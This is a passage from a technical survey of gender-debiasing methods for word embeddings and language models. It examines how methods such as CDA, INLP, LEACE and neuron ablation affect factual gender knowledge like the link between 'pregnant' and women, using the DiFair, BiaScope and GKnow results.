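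This fall suggests that the penalty may also erase the difference in how likely "pregnant" is for women and men. The formula constrains neither "pregnant" nor "doctor", yet the difference for "doctor" after "he is a" and "she is a" almost disappeared. Qian and colleagues also measured whether the vectors of occupations were closer to male words or to their female partners, and this gap shrank from 0.528 to 0.002. The simplest explanation is that the vectors of "he" and "she" had become nearly identical. Many language models use the same vectors for reading words as for predicting them, so a penalty on the predictions would also change how the model represents the words it reads.

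If the model represents "he is" and "she is" almost identically, it has to give "pregnant" almost the same probability after both. Qian and colleagues don't say whether their model shared its vectors in this way, and they didn't test "pregnant". They could have tested it by replacing the occupation in their existing templates with "pregnant" and dropping the "a".

### When a correct link counts as bias

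The co-occurrence score has its own difficulty with unpaired words. It uses this formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w}\big|\log c(w,m) - \log c(w,f)\big|$$

Here $c(w,m)$ and $c(w,f)$ count how often the word $w$ occurs near male and female words. The sum covers all $n$ neutral words, defined as every word outside the 223 pairs except those that rarely occur near gendered words.

If "pregnant" occurs 98 times near female words and twice near male ones, it contributes log 98 − log 2, or about 3.9, to the sum. If a model writes about pregnant men as often as pregnant women, "pregnant" contributes 0. A correct association therefore raises the measured bias, and a model that loses it gets a better score. If a word appears only near female words, as "womb" might, the formula requires the logarithm of zero, which isn't finite. The published scores are finite, so the program must have handled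 such words, perhaps by skipping them.

A few dozen strongly gendered words can noticeably change an average over thousands. If the score covered 5,000 words, and 50 of them were unpaired words that lean as strongly as "pregnant", those 50 would add 0.039 to the average, nearly a fifth of the 0.218 measured with $\lambda$ at 1. CDA scored only 0.010 better than that model, and thirteen such words could explain the whole difference if CDA had removed their lean and the new loss had not. These word counts are invented, but they show why a small advantage on this score is weak evidence of less stereotyping.

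### Equalising in newer models

Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, object that CDA removes meaning from "unpaired gender-oriented words such as bikini and beard". Their own penalty, for BERT, adds up the differences between the raw scores of paired words:

$$\text{Loss}_{reg} = \sum_{i=1}^{s}|f(x_i)-f(y_i)|$$

This is the 2019 penalty without the averaging, because the difference between two words' raw scores equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. It applies only where the model is predicting a neutral word, but every noun outside the list of gendered words counts as neutral.

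BERT learns by predicting hidden words. Yarrabelly and colleagues prevent it from using gendered words to predict neutral nouns, or neutral nouns to predict gendered words. So BERT can't use "she" to predict "womb", or the reverse, unless "womb" is on the gendered list. The restriction doesn't cover "pregnant" because it is an adjective. BERT can therefore use "pregnant" to predict the pronoun in "She is pregnant", but it can't use "pregnancy" to predict the pronoun in "She announced the pregnancy". This difference is odd because the two words carry the same information about sex.

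They also tried a version that labels words as male, female or neutral, so the words don't need partners. It trains the model to predict the opposite label for each hidden gendered word. Afterwards, the model gave both "he" and "she" very low probabilities in "[blank] is a doctor", so it had become fairer partly by avoiding those pronouns.

A method from August 2026 equalises in the other direction. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, write prompts that differ only in the person they describe, such as a woman or a man who often appears in a hospital. They then train the model to make the same predictions after each version:

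$$\text{loss} = \frac{D_{KL}(p_1\,\|\,\bar{p}) + \dots + D_{KL}(p_n\,\|\,\bar{p})}{n}$$

Each $p_i$ is the full set of next-word probabilities after one of the $n$ versions of the prompt, $\bar{p}$ is the average of these sets, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far one set is from that average. The loss directly includes "pregnant" because $p_i$ covers the whole vocabulary. If "pregnant" has a probability of 0.98% after "She is" and 0.01% after "He is", the loss pushes the two probabilities closer together.

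The method needs no list of gender pairs, but it makes no exception for facts about the body. Its example prompts are about jobs, where "pregnant" is an unlikely next word, so the direct damage may be small. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of whether models prefer stereotyped sentences, the method lowered BERT's gender score from 58.01 to the ideal 50.00 and Llama 2's from 60.30 to 54.07.

A model can also be trained towards a target other than equal probability. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, point out that biological differences make equality undesirable in some health uses. They trained models towards either an even split or the real share of men and women in each profession. Dental assistants are 92% female in the US figures they used, so the second target for that job is 92%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1,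 training reduced the average distance from the real shares by 57%.

Shrestha and Srinivasan's method needs pairs only to measure gender, and they used eleven. The target is set for the other word in the sentence, which needs no counterpart, so "pregnant" could have a target of 99% female while "nurse" had one of 50%. They tested only professions. Using real-world shares as targets for every word would preserve women's association with dental assisting as well as with pregnancy, so someone would still have to decide which target suits each word.

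### A loss that takes context into account

Qian and colleagues suggested a different improvement. A context-aware loss would distinguish biased uses of gendered words from unbiased ones and "only penalize the biased version". They left this to future work and gave no formula, but the simplest version would add a switch $s_t$ to the original:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(L^{CE}(t) + \lambda s_t L^B(t)\Big)$$

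The switch would be 0 where the context establishes someone's sex and 1 elsewhere. The penalty of 6.0 would disappear after "the pregnant" but still apply after "the nurse said that". A list of unpaired words could help set the switch, since a word can indicate someone's sex without having a counterpart.

Researchers had already built something similar for image captions. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, wanted a captioning model to judge gender from the person in a photograph, not from a nearby snowboard or kitchen. They made a copy of each training image with the person blanked out, and penalised any difference between the probabilities of "woman" and "man" on that copy. On the original image, they used a second penalty that rewards a confident choice. For a picture of a woman, it is roughly

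$$\frac{P(\text{man})}{P(\text{woman})}$$

With the probabilities from the earlier example, 0.001 and 0.40, this comes to 0.0025, compared with 6.0 under Qian and colleagues' loss. A visible pregnancy would fall inside the blanked-out area and so count as legitimate evidence. Burns and colleagues found that their model misjudged gender least often when they used both penalties. The method depends on outlines that people had already drawn around everyone in the photographs, and ordinary text has no equivalent marking of which words are evidence of sex.

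The second penalty also matters for text. Qin, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *LFTF*, fine-tuned language models to balance "he" and "she" after prompts such as "The nurse smiled because". They trained only on prompts that gave no sign of the person's sex, which is roughly what a perfect switch would do. They then tested the models on prompts that also contained a hint, such as "his" or "her". The hint score is the probability of the matching pronoun minus that of the other one, so 0 means the model ignores the hint.

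Retraining all of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, cut the average gap between "he" and "she" on the shortest neutral prompts from 0.28 to 0.01, but it also cut the hint score from 0.53 to 0.007. The model had learned to split its predictions evenly even when the sentence showed which pronoun was right. If "her" no longer affects the choice of pronoun, "pregnant" probably doesn't either. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose slightly, so the problem didn't show up there.

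Retraining only the last of the model's blocks (the layers that text passes through in turn) worked much better. The gap fell to 0.10 and the hint score rose to 0.67. But the same approach reduced Llama 3's hint score from 0.53 to 0.39, and Qwen's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 50% to 37%.

In their paper, Qin and colleagues give the loss as the sum of the probabilities of "he" and "she". Minimizing this sum would push both probabilities towards zero. But their retrained Llama 3 gives each word a probability of about 50% after a prompt about a nurse, so their program probably used the sum of the negative logarithms, which is lowest when each probability is 50%.

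Debiasing can also be switched on and off after training. In *Acmite* (October 2026), Lan, Cheng and colleagues train a small add-on to a language model and activate it only when the input resembles a stereotype. Otherwise the original model answers, with its knowledge of pregnancy unchanged. This system comes closest to what Qian and colleagues proposed, but it switches debiasing on for a whole input instead of for single words, so it can't treat the stereotype and the fact in "The pregnant nurse said that" separately.

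## What debiased models get wrong

Much of the damage described so far is inferred from how the methods work, because few researchers have checked what information about gender a debiased model retains. In 2025, Limisiewicz and colleagues still called the preservation of useful features that correlate with bias "especially underresearched". Three sets of test sentences do measure it. DiFair and GKnow separate factual gender from stereotypes, and BiaScope contains facts that a model should retain after debiasing. Researchers found losses with all three, though not for every debiasing method. However, few of the sentences depend on words like "pregnant".

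### Two gaps, only one of which should close

In 2023, Zakizadeh and colleagues built DiFair, a dataset of 2,506 English sentences, about three quarters of them from Wikipedia and the rest from Reddit. They hid one gendered word in each sentence for a model to fill in. In 1,522 neutral sentences, nothing shows the person's gender, as in "[blank] died praying to god to forgive the assailants". The other 984 contain a clue, such as "lady" in "The lady made [blank] Spurs debut in the North London derby".

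For each sentence, they compared the probability of the likeliest female word, $p_f$, with that of the likeliest male word, $p_m$. The gap between the two should be large in the 984 gender-specific sentences and close to zero in the neutral ones. They calculated three scores:

$$\text{GSS} = \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{\text{specific}} |p_f - p_m| \qquad \text{GNS} = 1 - \frac{1}{N_n}\sum_{\text{neutral}} |p_f - p_m| \qquad \text{GIS} = \frac{2\cdot \text{GSS}\cdot \text{GNS}}{\text{GSS}+\text{GNS}}$$

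$N_s$ and $N_n$ are the numbers of specific and neutral sentences. The gender-specific score (GSS) is the average gap where the sentence makes the gender clear, and the gender-neutral score (GNS) is 1 minus the average gap where it doesn't. The gender invariance score (GIS) combines the two and is low if either one is low. Multiplied by 100, the GIS was 93.85 for a person who did the same task and 70.01 for the best model.

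Here are the results for the base version of BERT:

| Debiasing method | Combined | Gender-neutral | Gender-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.82 | 63.91 | 58.02 |
| Dropout | 61.15 | 68.59 | 55.17 |
| Orthogonal projection | 59.97 | 60.46 | 59.50 |
| CDA | 48.85 | 86.44 | 34.05 |
| ADELE | 48.08 | 80.21 | 34.32 |
| Auto-Debias | 24.16 | 91.80 | 13.91 |

ADELE trains a small add-on to the model on swapped text. Auto-Debias searches for prompts on which the model's predictions for the two genders differ most, then trains the model to make those predictions match. The dropout method, which needs no word pairs, trains the model further with more of the network randomly switched off. Orthogonal projection is meant to remove gender from the model's internal vectors, roughly as hard debiasing does for word vectors.

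CDA cut BERT's gender-specific score by two fifths, and Auto-Debias cut it by three quarters. Both made the model much more neutral, but the losses outweighed that gain, so the combined score fell.

Some methods did little harm. Dropout lowered BERT's gender-specific score by less than 3 points and that of RoBERTa, a similar model, by less than 1 point, while raising RoBERTa's neutrality from 73.38 to 78.90. Orthogonal projection did not lower BERT's gender-specific score, but it made the model slightly less neutral, so it failed to debias it. It worked better on RoBERTa, raising neutrality by about 7 points, but it lowered the gender-specific score by about 4.5.

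Dropout isn't always safe. On BERT-large, it cut the gender-specific score from 64.83 to 19.70. Zakizadeh and colleagues suggest this model may depend on a few pathways for gender, which the extra dropout happened to prune.

The gender-specific score measures the gap between the probabilities a model gives "she" and "he", but not which is higher. If a model gives "she" 90% and "he" 5% before "gave birth to a daughter", the gap is 85 points, and it is the same if the two probabilities are swapped. A lower score therefore means that the probabilities are closer together, but it doesn't show how often the model is wrong.

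Zakizadeh and colleagues checked whether the scores dropped only because the debiased models had become worse at filling in blanks. They counted how often the model's top prediction in the gender-specific sentences was a gendered word, whether male or female. This fell from 80% to 71% with CDA and to 63% with Auto-Debias, far too little to account for the drop in the scores. The debiased models still usually predicted a word like "he" or "she" for the gap, but with less certainty about which one.

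### Seventy sentences about bodies

In one of DiFair's five categories of gender-specific sentences, a biological fact indicates the gender. This category is close to the subject of unpaired words because its three published examples mention giving birth, breast cancer and a beard, none of which has a true counterpart for the other sex. It contains 70 sentences, or 7% of the gender-specific ones.

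The earlier arithmetic suggests that CDA should damage these sentences more than sentences in which one pronoun determines another, because it swaps both pronouns together but leaves the childbirth where it was. Here are the gender-specific scores before and after CDA for three of the categories:

| Model | Another pronoun shows the gender | A gendered noun shows it | A biological fact shows it |
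|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.67 → 50.80 | 53.82 → 27.17 | 53.97 → 30.85 |
| BERT-large | 70.22 → 61.59 | 61.20 → 46.17 | 60.76 → 31.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | 63.26 → 44.08 | 52.63 → 31.95 | 46.97 → 25.93 |
| ALBERT-large | 51.02 → 44.31 | 42.28 → 18.90 | 20.54 → 11.98 |

In all four models, the biological sentences lost 42% to 49% of their score, while the pronoun sentences lost 12% to 30%. This is consistent with the idea that having a counterpart protects a word.

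The middle column fits less well. Nouns like "lady" have partners too, so those sentences should have held up about as well as the pronoun ones. Instead, they lost between 25% and 55%, and in two of the models they did worse than the biological sentences. Having a partner evidently isn't the only thing that matters. Some of the nouns may have been missing from the program's swap list, or the swaps may have been inconsistent.

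CDA also left the biological gap far from zero, although "gave birth" would occur equally often with both pronouns in fully swapped text. One likely reason is that Zakizadeh and colleagues started with the finished BERT-base model and trained it further on swapped copies of a tenth of Wikipedia, so it kept some of what it had learned from ordinary text.

Auto-Debias also did the most damage here, reducing BERT-base's score on the biological sentences from 53.97 to 9.70. If the likeliest male and female words shared all the probability, a gap of 9.70 points would be a split of about 55% to 45%, which is only slightly better than chance for a sentence about giving birth.

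Orthogonal projection raised the score on these sentences from 53.97 to 60.44 for BERT-base and from 46.97 to 50.28 for RoBERTa. The RoBERTa result is more encouraging because that model also became more neutral. But a 3-point change on only 70 sentences could easily be chance, and a model could also score higher by being more confidently wrong.

### Facts that should survive

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether debiasing changes a model's answers in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*. Their test, BiaScope, includes statements that debiasing should leave alone, such as "My mom gives birth to me". GPT-4 wrote the statements, and five annotators checked that each was common knowledge and free of bias.

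The retention score is the share of $n$ statements on which the debiased model makes the same prediction as the original model:

$$\text{RS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\text{original prediction}_i = \text{debiased prediction}_i\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they don't. The score measures agreement with the original model, not correctness, so the original model always scores 100%. If BERT had wrongly answered that dads give birth and debiasing had corrected this, the debiased model's retention score would have gone down.

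The score also doesn't measure confidence. If a model's probability for "mom" falls from 95% to 51%, the score still counts the fact as fully retained, so BiaScope would miss most of the weakening that DiFair detects. But when BiaScope does record a loss, the model has changed its answer.

Chen and colleagues compared retention with bias scores on CrowS-Pairs and on StereoSet, in which a model chooses among a stereotyped word, an anti-stereotyped word and an unrelated one. On both tests, 50 is ideal and a higher score means more stereotyping. These are the gender results for BERT:

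| Method | What it does | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.28 | 57.25 | 100.00 |
| CDA | Trains on swapped text | 59.61 | 56.11 | 75.00 |
| Dropout | Switches off more of the network in extra training | 60.68 | 55.34 | 87.50 |
| SentenceDebias | Removes gender directions from sentence vectors | 59.37 | 52.29 | 70.83 |
| Self-Debias | Adjusts the output while the model runs | 59.34 | 52.29 | 68.75 |
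| INLP | Removes one gender direction after another | 56.66 | 51.15 | 66.67 |
| MABEL | Trains on pairs of logically related sentences | 56.25 | 50.76 | 66.67 |
| Auto-Debias | Equalises predictions on prompts it has searched for | 59.65 | 48.43 | 58.33 |

The table lists the methods from most to least stereotyped by CrowS-Pairs score. Apart from dropout, retention falls or stays level down the table. CDA changed a quarter of the answers and barely reduced bias. GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI, also lost facts, with retention of 67.86% after CDA and 60.71% after INLP. FAST, an editing method that Chen and colleagues introduced with the test, had 95.83% retention on BERT.

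Chen and colleagues don't give the number of retention statements. An earlier paper by the same team, *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing* (2024), doesn't either, though it reports the same BERT figures for these methods as "differentiation score". Every retention score in the table is a multiple of one forty-eighth, so the gender set for BERT probably had about 48 statements.

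If so, CDA changed 12 answers, INLP 16 and Auto-Debias 20. Changes to 12 or more of 48 answers are hard to dismiss, but CDA and INLP differ by only four, which is too few to rank them.

Only some of the statements concern words without counterparts. Chen and colleagues give nine examples about men and women, and four of them involve reproduction or sexual anatomy: giving birth, contributing sperm, having testes and a penis, and breast development. The others include "The countess there is my mom", whose gendered words have counterparts, and "Females tend to live longer", which is true on average but tells you little about any one person. A model could therefore score lower on retention without doing any worse on the statements about bodies.

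### Why facts and stereotypes fall together

Chen and colleagues noticed that editing the middle layers of BERT reduced bias but also retention, and concluded that the model stores biased knowledge there together with other knowledge. GKnow (Veloso and Schütze, May 2026) examined this overlap in much more detail in two openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B.

The prompts Veloso and Schütze used come in matching factual and stereotypical versions, such as "The woman is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't". They used 6,992 of the 91,490 prompts in the full set.

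The researchers first looked for circuits, small parts of a model's internal network that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. To find one, they replaced the subject of a prompt with one of the opposite gender, estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in the answer, and kept the most important ones. They wanted the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. A circuit of 10,000 connections is less than 1% of either model.

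A circuit found for one task can also work on another. One of Llama's circuits came from prompts that ask for a gender based on a stereotype, such as "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:". It fully recovered the model's performance on prompts like "She identifies as", where the pronoun gives the answer. Circuits for factual prompts also did well on stereotypical ones.

Part of this overlap is expected, because both kinds of prompt require the model to produce a word like "female", and it needs some components just for that. Circuits transferred somewhat better between prompts that called for the same kind of answer. Circuits for naming a gender recovered an average of 77.2% of performance on other gender-naming prompts and 72.9% on pronoun prompts. So the circuits alone don't prove that the model stores the fact and the stereotype together.

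The second experiment is more convincing because it tests a real debiasing technique. Other researchers have tried to reduce bias by neuron ablation, which means switching off individual neurons, the small units that a network consists of. To decide which neurons to switch off, Veloso and Schütze gave each one a score:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \frac{\bar{w}}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\big(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar{w}\big)}{\partial w}$$

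Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal level of activity and $P$ is the probability of the expected answer. The program turns the neuron up from zero to its normal level in $m$ = 20 steps and measures how quickly $P$ is changing at each step. It then averages those rates and multiplies the average by $\bar{w}$ to get the neuron's score. A neuron with a high score contributes a lot to the expected answer.

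They chose the 50 highest-scoring neurons on prompts about stereotypes, as someone trying to debias the model would, and set their activity to zero. These are the results for Llama, as shares of three possible answers:

| Type of prompt | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | Expected gender | 67.66% | 47.03% |
| Stereotypical | Opposite gender | 28.90% | 23.81% |
| Stereotypical | Neutral ("they" or "person") | 3.43% | 29.16% |
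| Factual | Expected gender | 91.49% | 79.86% |
| Factual | Opposite gender | 7.17% | 12.38% |
| Factual | Neutral ("they" or "person") | 1.33% | 7.77% |

On stereotypical prompts, this is a fairly good result, because most of the lost probability went to neutral words. On factual prompts, the expected answer lost nearly 12 percentage points. A little over half of that went to neutral words, which aren't always wrong, but the rest went to the opposite gender. Before the change, Llama preferred the expected answer on every factual prompt. After it, Llama preferred the opposite gender on 5.5% of them and a neutral word on another 5%.

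Switching off 50 random neurons changed almost nothing, so the loss doesn't come from damaging the network in general. Veloso and Schütze also switched off neurons that scored highly only on the stereotypical prompts. If Llama stored its stereotypes separately, this should have reduced the stereotypes and spared the facts. It did almost nothing to either. The expected answer went from 67.67% to 67.96% on stereotypical prompts and from 91.50% to 91.78% on factual ones. The neurons that mattered for stereotypes were the ones Llama also used for facts, at least as far as this method can identify them.

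The size of the loss depends on the model and the details of the technique. Switching off only 10 neurons lowered Llama's score by 4.07 points on stereotypical prompts and 1.37 on factual ones. In another version of the experiment, Veloso and Schütze set 50 neurons to their average activity instead of zero. This harmed Llama less, lowering its factual score only from 91.49% to 88.20%. But Olmo's score for the expected answer fell from 63.66% to 49.77% on stereotypical prompts and from 90.07% to 57.53% on factual ones, a drop more than twice as large for the factual prompts.

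Ablation can affect grammar too. Across a set of pronoun prompts, switching off 5 neurons in Olmo reduced the total number of personal pronouns among its ten most likely next words from 308 to 130 and increased the number of base-form verbs from 232 to 344. Some of such a model's apparent neutrality comes from producing fewer pronouns.

GKnow's factual words are pronouns, names, words like "female", and nouns such as "sister", "waitress" and "duke". Nearly all the nouns have partners, and none of the words are about pregnancy or anatomy, so GKnow doesn't test "pregnant" directly. The experiment is still relevant, because if a model uses the same neurons for "sister" as for "nurse", there is no obvious reason why "pregnant" would have its own, though nobody seems to have checked whether it does.

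### How a bias score hides the loss

Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 80% and "he" 20% after a sentence about a nurse, and 95% and 5% after a sentence about a pregnant neighbour. A debiasing method then changes the probabilities to 50% and 50% in both cases. The debiased model would get a perfect score on a test that contained only the nurse sentence.

This is close to what happened with Auto-Debias. DiFair's scores convert back into average gaps between male and female words. Before debiasing, BERT-base had a gap of 36.09 points on neutral sentences (100 minus 63.91) and 58.02 on gender-specific sentences. The table below shows the share of each gap that remained after debiasing. An ideal method would leave 0% of the neutral gap and at least 100% of the gender-specific gap.

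| Method | Gap left on neutral sentences | Gap left on gender-specific sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Debias | 23% | 24% |
| CDA | 38% | 59% |
| ADELE | 55% | 59% |
| Dropout | 87% | 95% |
| Orthogonal projection | 110% | 103% |

Auto-Debias shrank the unwanted gap and the useful gap by almost exactly the same proportion, so it reduced the effect of gender whether or not a sentence called for it. CDA was more selective on this model, but on RoBERTa it removed a larger share of the useful gap (43%) than of the unwanted one (35%).

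Auto-Debias ranks first of these five methods on neutrality and orthogonal projection ranks last, but ranking them by how much factual gender they preserve exactly reverses the order.

A model can even look fair because it is weak. DistilBERT, a smaller copy of BERT that wasn't made to reduce bias, scored 93.55 for neutrality, higher than any debiased version of BERT-base. But its gender-specific score was only 30.05. Zakizadeh and colleagues found that it was worse at filling in gendered words in general. They think it likely gave low probabilities to male and female words alike, which would make the gap between them small in any sentence.

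Veloso and Schütze saw the same problem when they ran StereoSet on Llama with 50 neurons switched off. The rate of stereotyped answers fell from 65.26% to 62.60%, and the rate of anti-stereotyped answers rose from 26.27% to 27.60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but both were in the direction debiasing aims for. The model also lost 12 points on factual prompts, which the StereoSet results did not show.

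General tests of language ability don't help much either. On GLUE, a collection of nine such tests, Chen and colleagues measured an average of 79.24 for the original BERT and 77.42 after Auto-Debias. Most of that small drop came from a single test, and on several others the debiased model did as well or slightly better. Yet the same model changed about two fifths of its answers on BiaScope. GLUE covers skills such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, which seldom requires knowing who can give birth.

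### Larger chat models

None of these three tests covers the large chat models that most people now use. For those, *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest equivalent. It tested ten language models on 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them the same.

A review of 37 earlier fairness tests found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. A model could get a perfect score on those 32 by ignoring group membership entirely. The consequences appear in ordinary use. In one example from the same paper, Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, wrongly answered that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women.

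Wang and colleagues use two scores, which play much the same role as the two halves of DiFair:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C} \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

When there is a real difference between the groups, $A$ counts the times the model picks the right group, $B$ the times it picks the wrong one, and $C$ the times it answers that there is no difference. $D$ and $E$ count the times it picks either group when it should have treated them alike. A model that always answers "no difference" gets 0 for DiffAware, even if it looks fair on other tests. Unlike DiFair's gender-specific score, DiffAware gives no credit for confidently choosing the wrong group.

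Researchers found that existing ways of reducing bias can backfire on these questions. For example, asking the model to remove bias from its answer sometimes led it to abandon a factually correct one. This is a milder problem than damage to the model itself, because the user can leave out the instruction.

Wang and colleagues separate questions of fact from questions of value, such as which group deserves more help to enter a profession. Their factual questions cover religion, occupations, US law and asylum, but not reproduction or anatomy, so the scores can't show whether a chat model would treat pregnancy as equally likely for men and women.

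The newest work in this line covers only the second kind. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran the value questions on ten models, including large recent ones such as Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.6-Luna. They argue that the models can recognise relevant differences but default to treating everyone the same because it is easier. Having each model decide whether a difference mattered before answering gave the best results in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

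If the same is true of facts, a heavily debiased chat model might still encode the fact that pregnancy nearly always implies a woman but fail to use it. Zhang and colleagues left out the factual questions because a wrong answer could also mean that the model had never learned the fact.

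## Methods that separate factual gender from stereotype

Since 2019, researchers have designed several methods to remove gender stereotypes from a model while keeping its facts about gender. People have to supply the distinction between the two, because it can't be read from the model's numbers. They can do this with lists of words, labelled groups, example sentences or individual stereotypes, and what they supply largely determines whether "pregnant" keeps its association with women.

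### Four sets of words

In *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) sort words into four sets. Words in the feminine and masculine sets should keep their gender, words in the neutral set should stay neutral, and words in the stereotypical set, such as "nurse" and "programmer", should lose the gender society attaches to them.

They then train an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder $E$ turns each word vector into a new one, and a decoder $D$ tries to reconstruct the original from it. The encoder's output is the debiased vector. Two smaller networks, $C_f$ and $C_m$, score how feminine and how masculine that output is, from 0 to 1. Training minimises a total of four losses, three of which concern gender and have very little weight:

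$$L = L_r + 0.0001\,(L_f + L_m + L_g)$$

The feminine loss rewards a score of 1 for words in the feminine set $V_f$ and a score of 0 for all the others:

$$L_f = \sum_{w \in V_f}\big(C_f(E(w)) - 1\big)^2 + \sum_{w \notin V_f} C_f(E(w))^2$$

The masculine loss $L_m$ works in the same way. The neutral and stereotypical sets share a single loss, which penalises any component along the gender direction $v_g$, and $L_r$ penalises poor reconstruction:

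$$L_g = \sum_{w \in V_n \cup V_s}\big(v_g \cdot E(w)\big)^2 \qquad L_r = \sum_{w}\big\|D(E(w)) - w\big\|^2$$

Suppose $C_f$ gives "pregnant" a score of 0.9. The word adds only 0.01 to $L_f$ if it is in the feminine set, but 0.81 if it is in the neutral set, where $L_g$ also penalizes the gender component of its embedding.

"Pregnant" can be in the feminine set without a masculine counterpart, which is an advance on hard debiasing's lists of pairs. But the method still needs pairs, because $v_g$ is the average difference between the encoded vectors of words such as "he" and "she". Kaneko and Bollegala also made little use of the option to include unpaired words. They filled the feminine and masculine sets with 223 words each from Zhao and colleagues' lists, and reused the words from their pairs. Qian and colleagues also had a list of 223 pairs, probably the same one, so most of the feminine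 words must have had counterparts.

Two annotators went through the 3,000 most frequent English words and agreed that 1,031 were neutral. The stereotypical set contains 166 professions from Bolukbasi and colleagues. Together, the four sets cover 1,643 words out of a vocabulary of 322,636, or about 0.5%. If the annotators saw "pregnant", they presumably rejected it as not neutral, but nothing in the procedure would then have moved it to the feminine set. The encoder applies what it learned from the listed words to every unlisted word, so how it treats "pregnant" would depend on whether the word's vector is more like that of "mother" or "nurse".

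Each word can be in only one set, which is awkward for a word like "nursing". The sorting also involves judgments that others might dispute. Kaneko and Bollegala want to keep the links between "beard" and men and between "bikini" and women, since both could help a system that recommends products. Unlike the first link, the second comes from a convention about clothes rather than a fact about bodies.

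Zhao and colleagues used 440 questions in which a program has to find the pair that matches "he" and "she". On these, the method raised the score of ordinary GloVe vectors from 80.2% to 84.3%. On the 40 questions with words missing from the training lists, it raised the score from 57.5% to 65%. An autoencoder with no gender losses scored 82.7% and 62.5% on the same two sets, and it chose the stereotyped pair almost as rarely (8.2% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the full method and 10.9% for ordinary GloVe). Most of the improvement therefore came from re-encoding the vectors. The gender losses may have added little because their weight was tiny. Kaneko and Bollegala had found that heavier weights made reconstruction worse.

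### Erasing the difference between two groups

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the list of pairs with two labelled groups. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. It does this by measuring each vector $x$ along some direction $w$.
2. Remove that component from every vector, so that the classifier has nothing left to measure.
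3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat.

If each $w_i$ has a length of 1, then $n$ rounds amount to multiplying every vector by

$$P = I - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i w_i^{\top}$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. Each round is the neutralising step of hard debiasing, with a direction that a program has learned instead of one that comes from pairs.

Ravfogel and colleagues still used one pair, "he" and "she", but only to label the words. They measured each of the 150,000 most common words along the line between the two. The 7,500 that leaned most towards "she" became the female group, the 7,500 that leaned most towards "he" became the male group, and 7,500 with almost no lean became a third group.

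After 35 rounds of removing learned directions, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the male and female groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, no better than guessing. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% for ten directions taken from the pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues. A small nonlinear network could still recover gender 85% of the time.

INLP almost certainly puts "pregnant", "mother" and "womb" in the female group, because it has no list of exempt words. It labels each word by its position between "she" and "he", without anyone deciding whether the word's gender should be removed, so it treats factual gender and stereotypes the same way. Hard debiasing at least protects "womb" and "uterus".

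First names show the effect. Before INLP, the nearest neighbours of "Robert" were "Richard", "William" and "James". Afterwards the nearest was "Pattinson". "Ruth" moved away from "Helen" and "Margaret" and towards "Etting" and "Gehrig", presumably because of the singer Ruth Etting and the baseball player Babe Ruth, who was Lou Gehrig's teammate. The vectors still contain information about which names appear together in text, but much less about which names belong to women. This fits INLP's low retention score on BiaScope.

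For some tasks, such as matching people to jobs, users want to remove this information. Ravfogel and colleagues also applied INLP to a program that predicts people's professions from short biographies, grouping the biographies by the person's gender. With BERT's vectors, the typical gap between how often the program correctly predicted men's and women's professions fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

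### One step instead of thirty-five

INLP removes many directions, and each removal can take other information with it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that removing much less is enough. If the two groups have the same average vector, no linear classifier can beat guessing, and if the averages differ, some linear classifier can. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector, so when the averages match, both groups get the same average score.

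Their method makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the overall average from the vector $x$. $W$ then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. $P$ picks out the part correlated with the group labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The result is the part to subtract from $x$. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that with two groups, this removes at most one direction from the rescaled space.

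LEACE needs no partners, only labels. But without partners to cancel out everything except gender, the average of a female group that contains "pregnant", "womb" and "menopause" also leans towards health. Suppose the vectors already vary equally in all directions and average zero, and the two groups' averages differ by 0.8 in gender and 0.2 in health. Take "pregnant" to be 0.6 in gender and 0.8 in health, as in the earlier example. Removing the direction (0.8, 0.2) leaves

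$$(0.6,\ 0.8) - 0.776 \times (0.970,\ 0.243) \approx (-0.15,\ 0.61)$$

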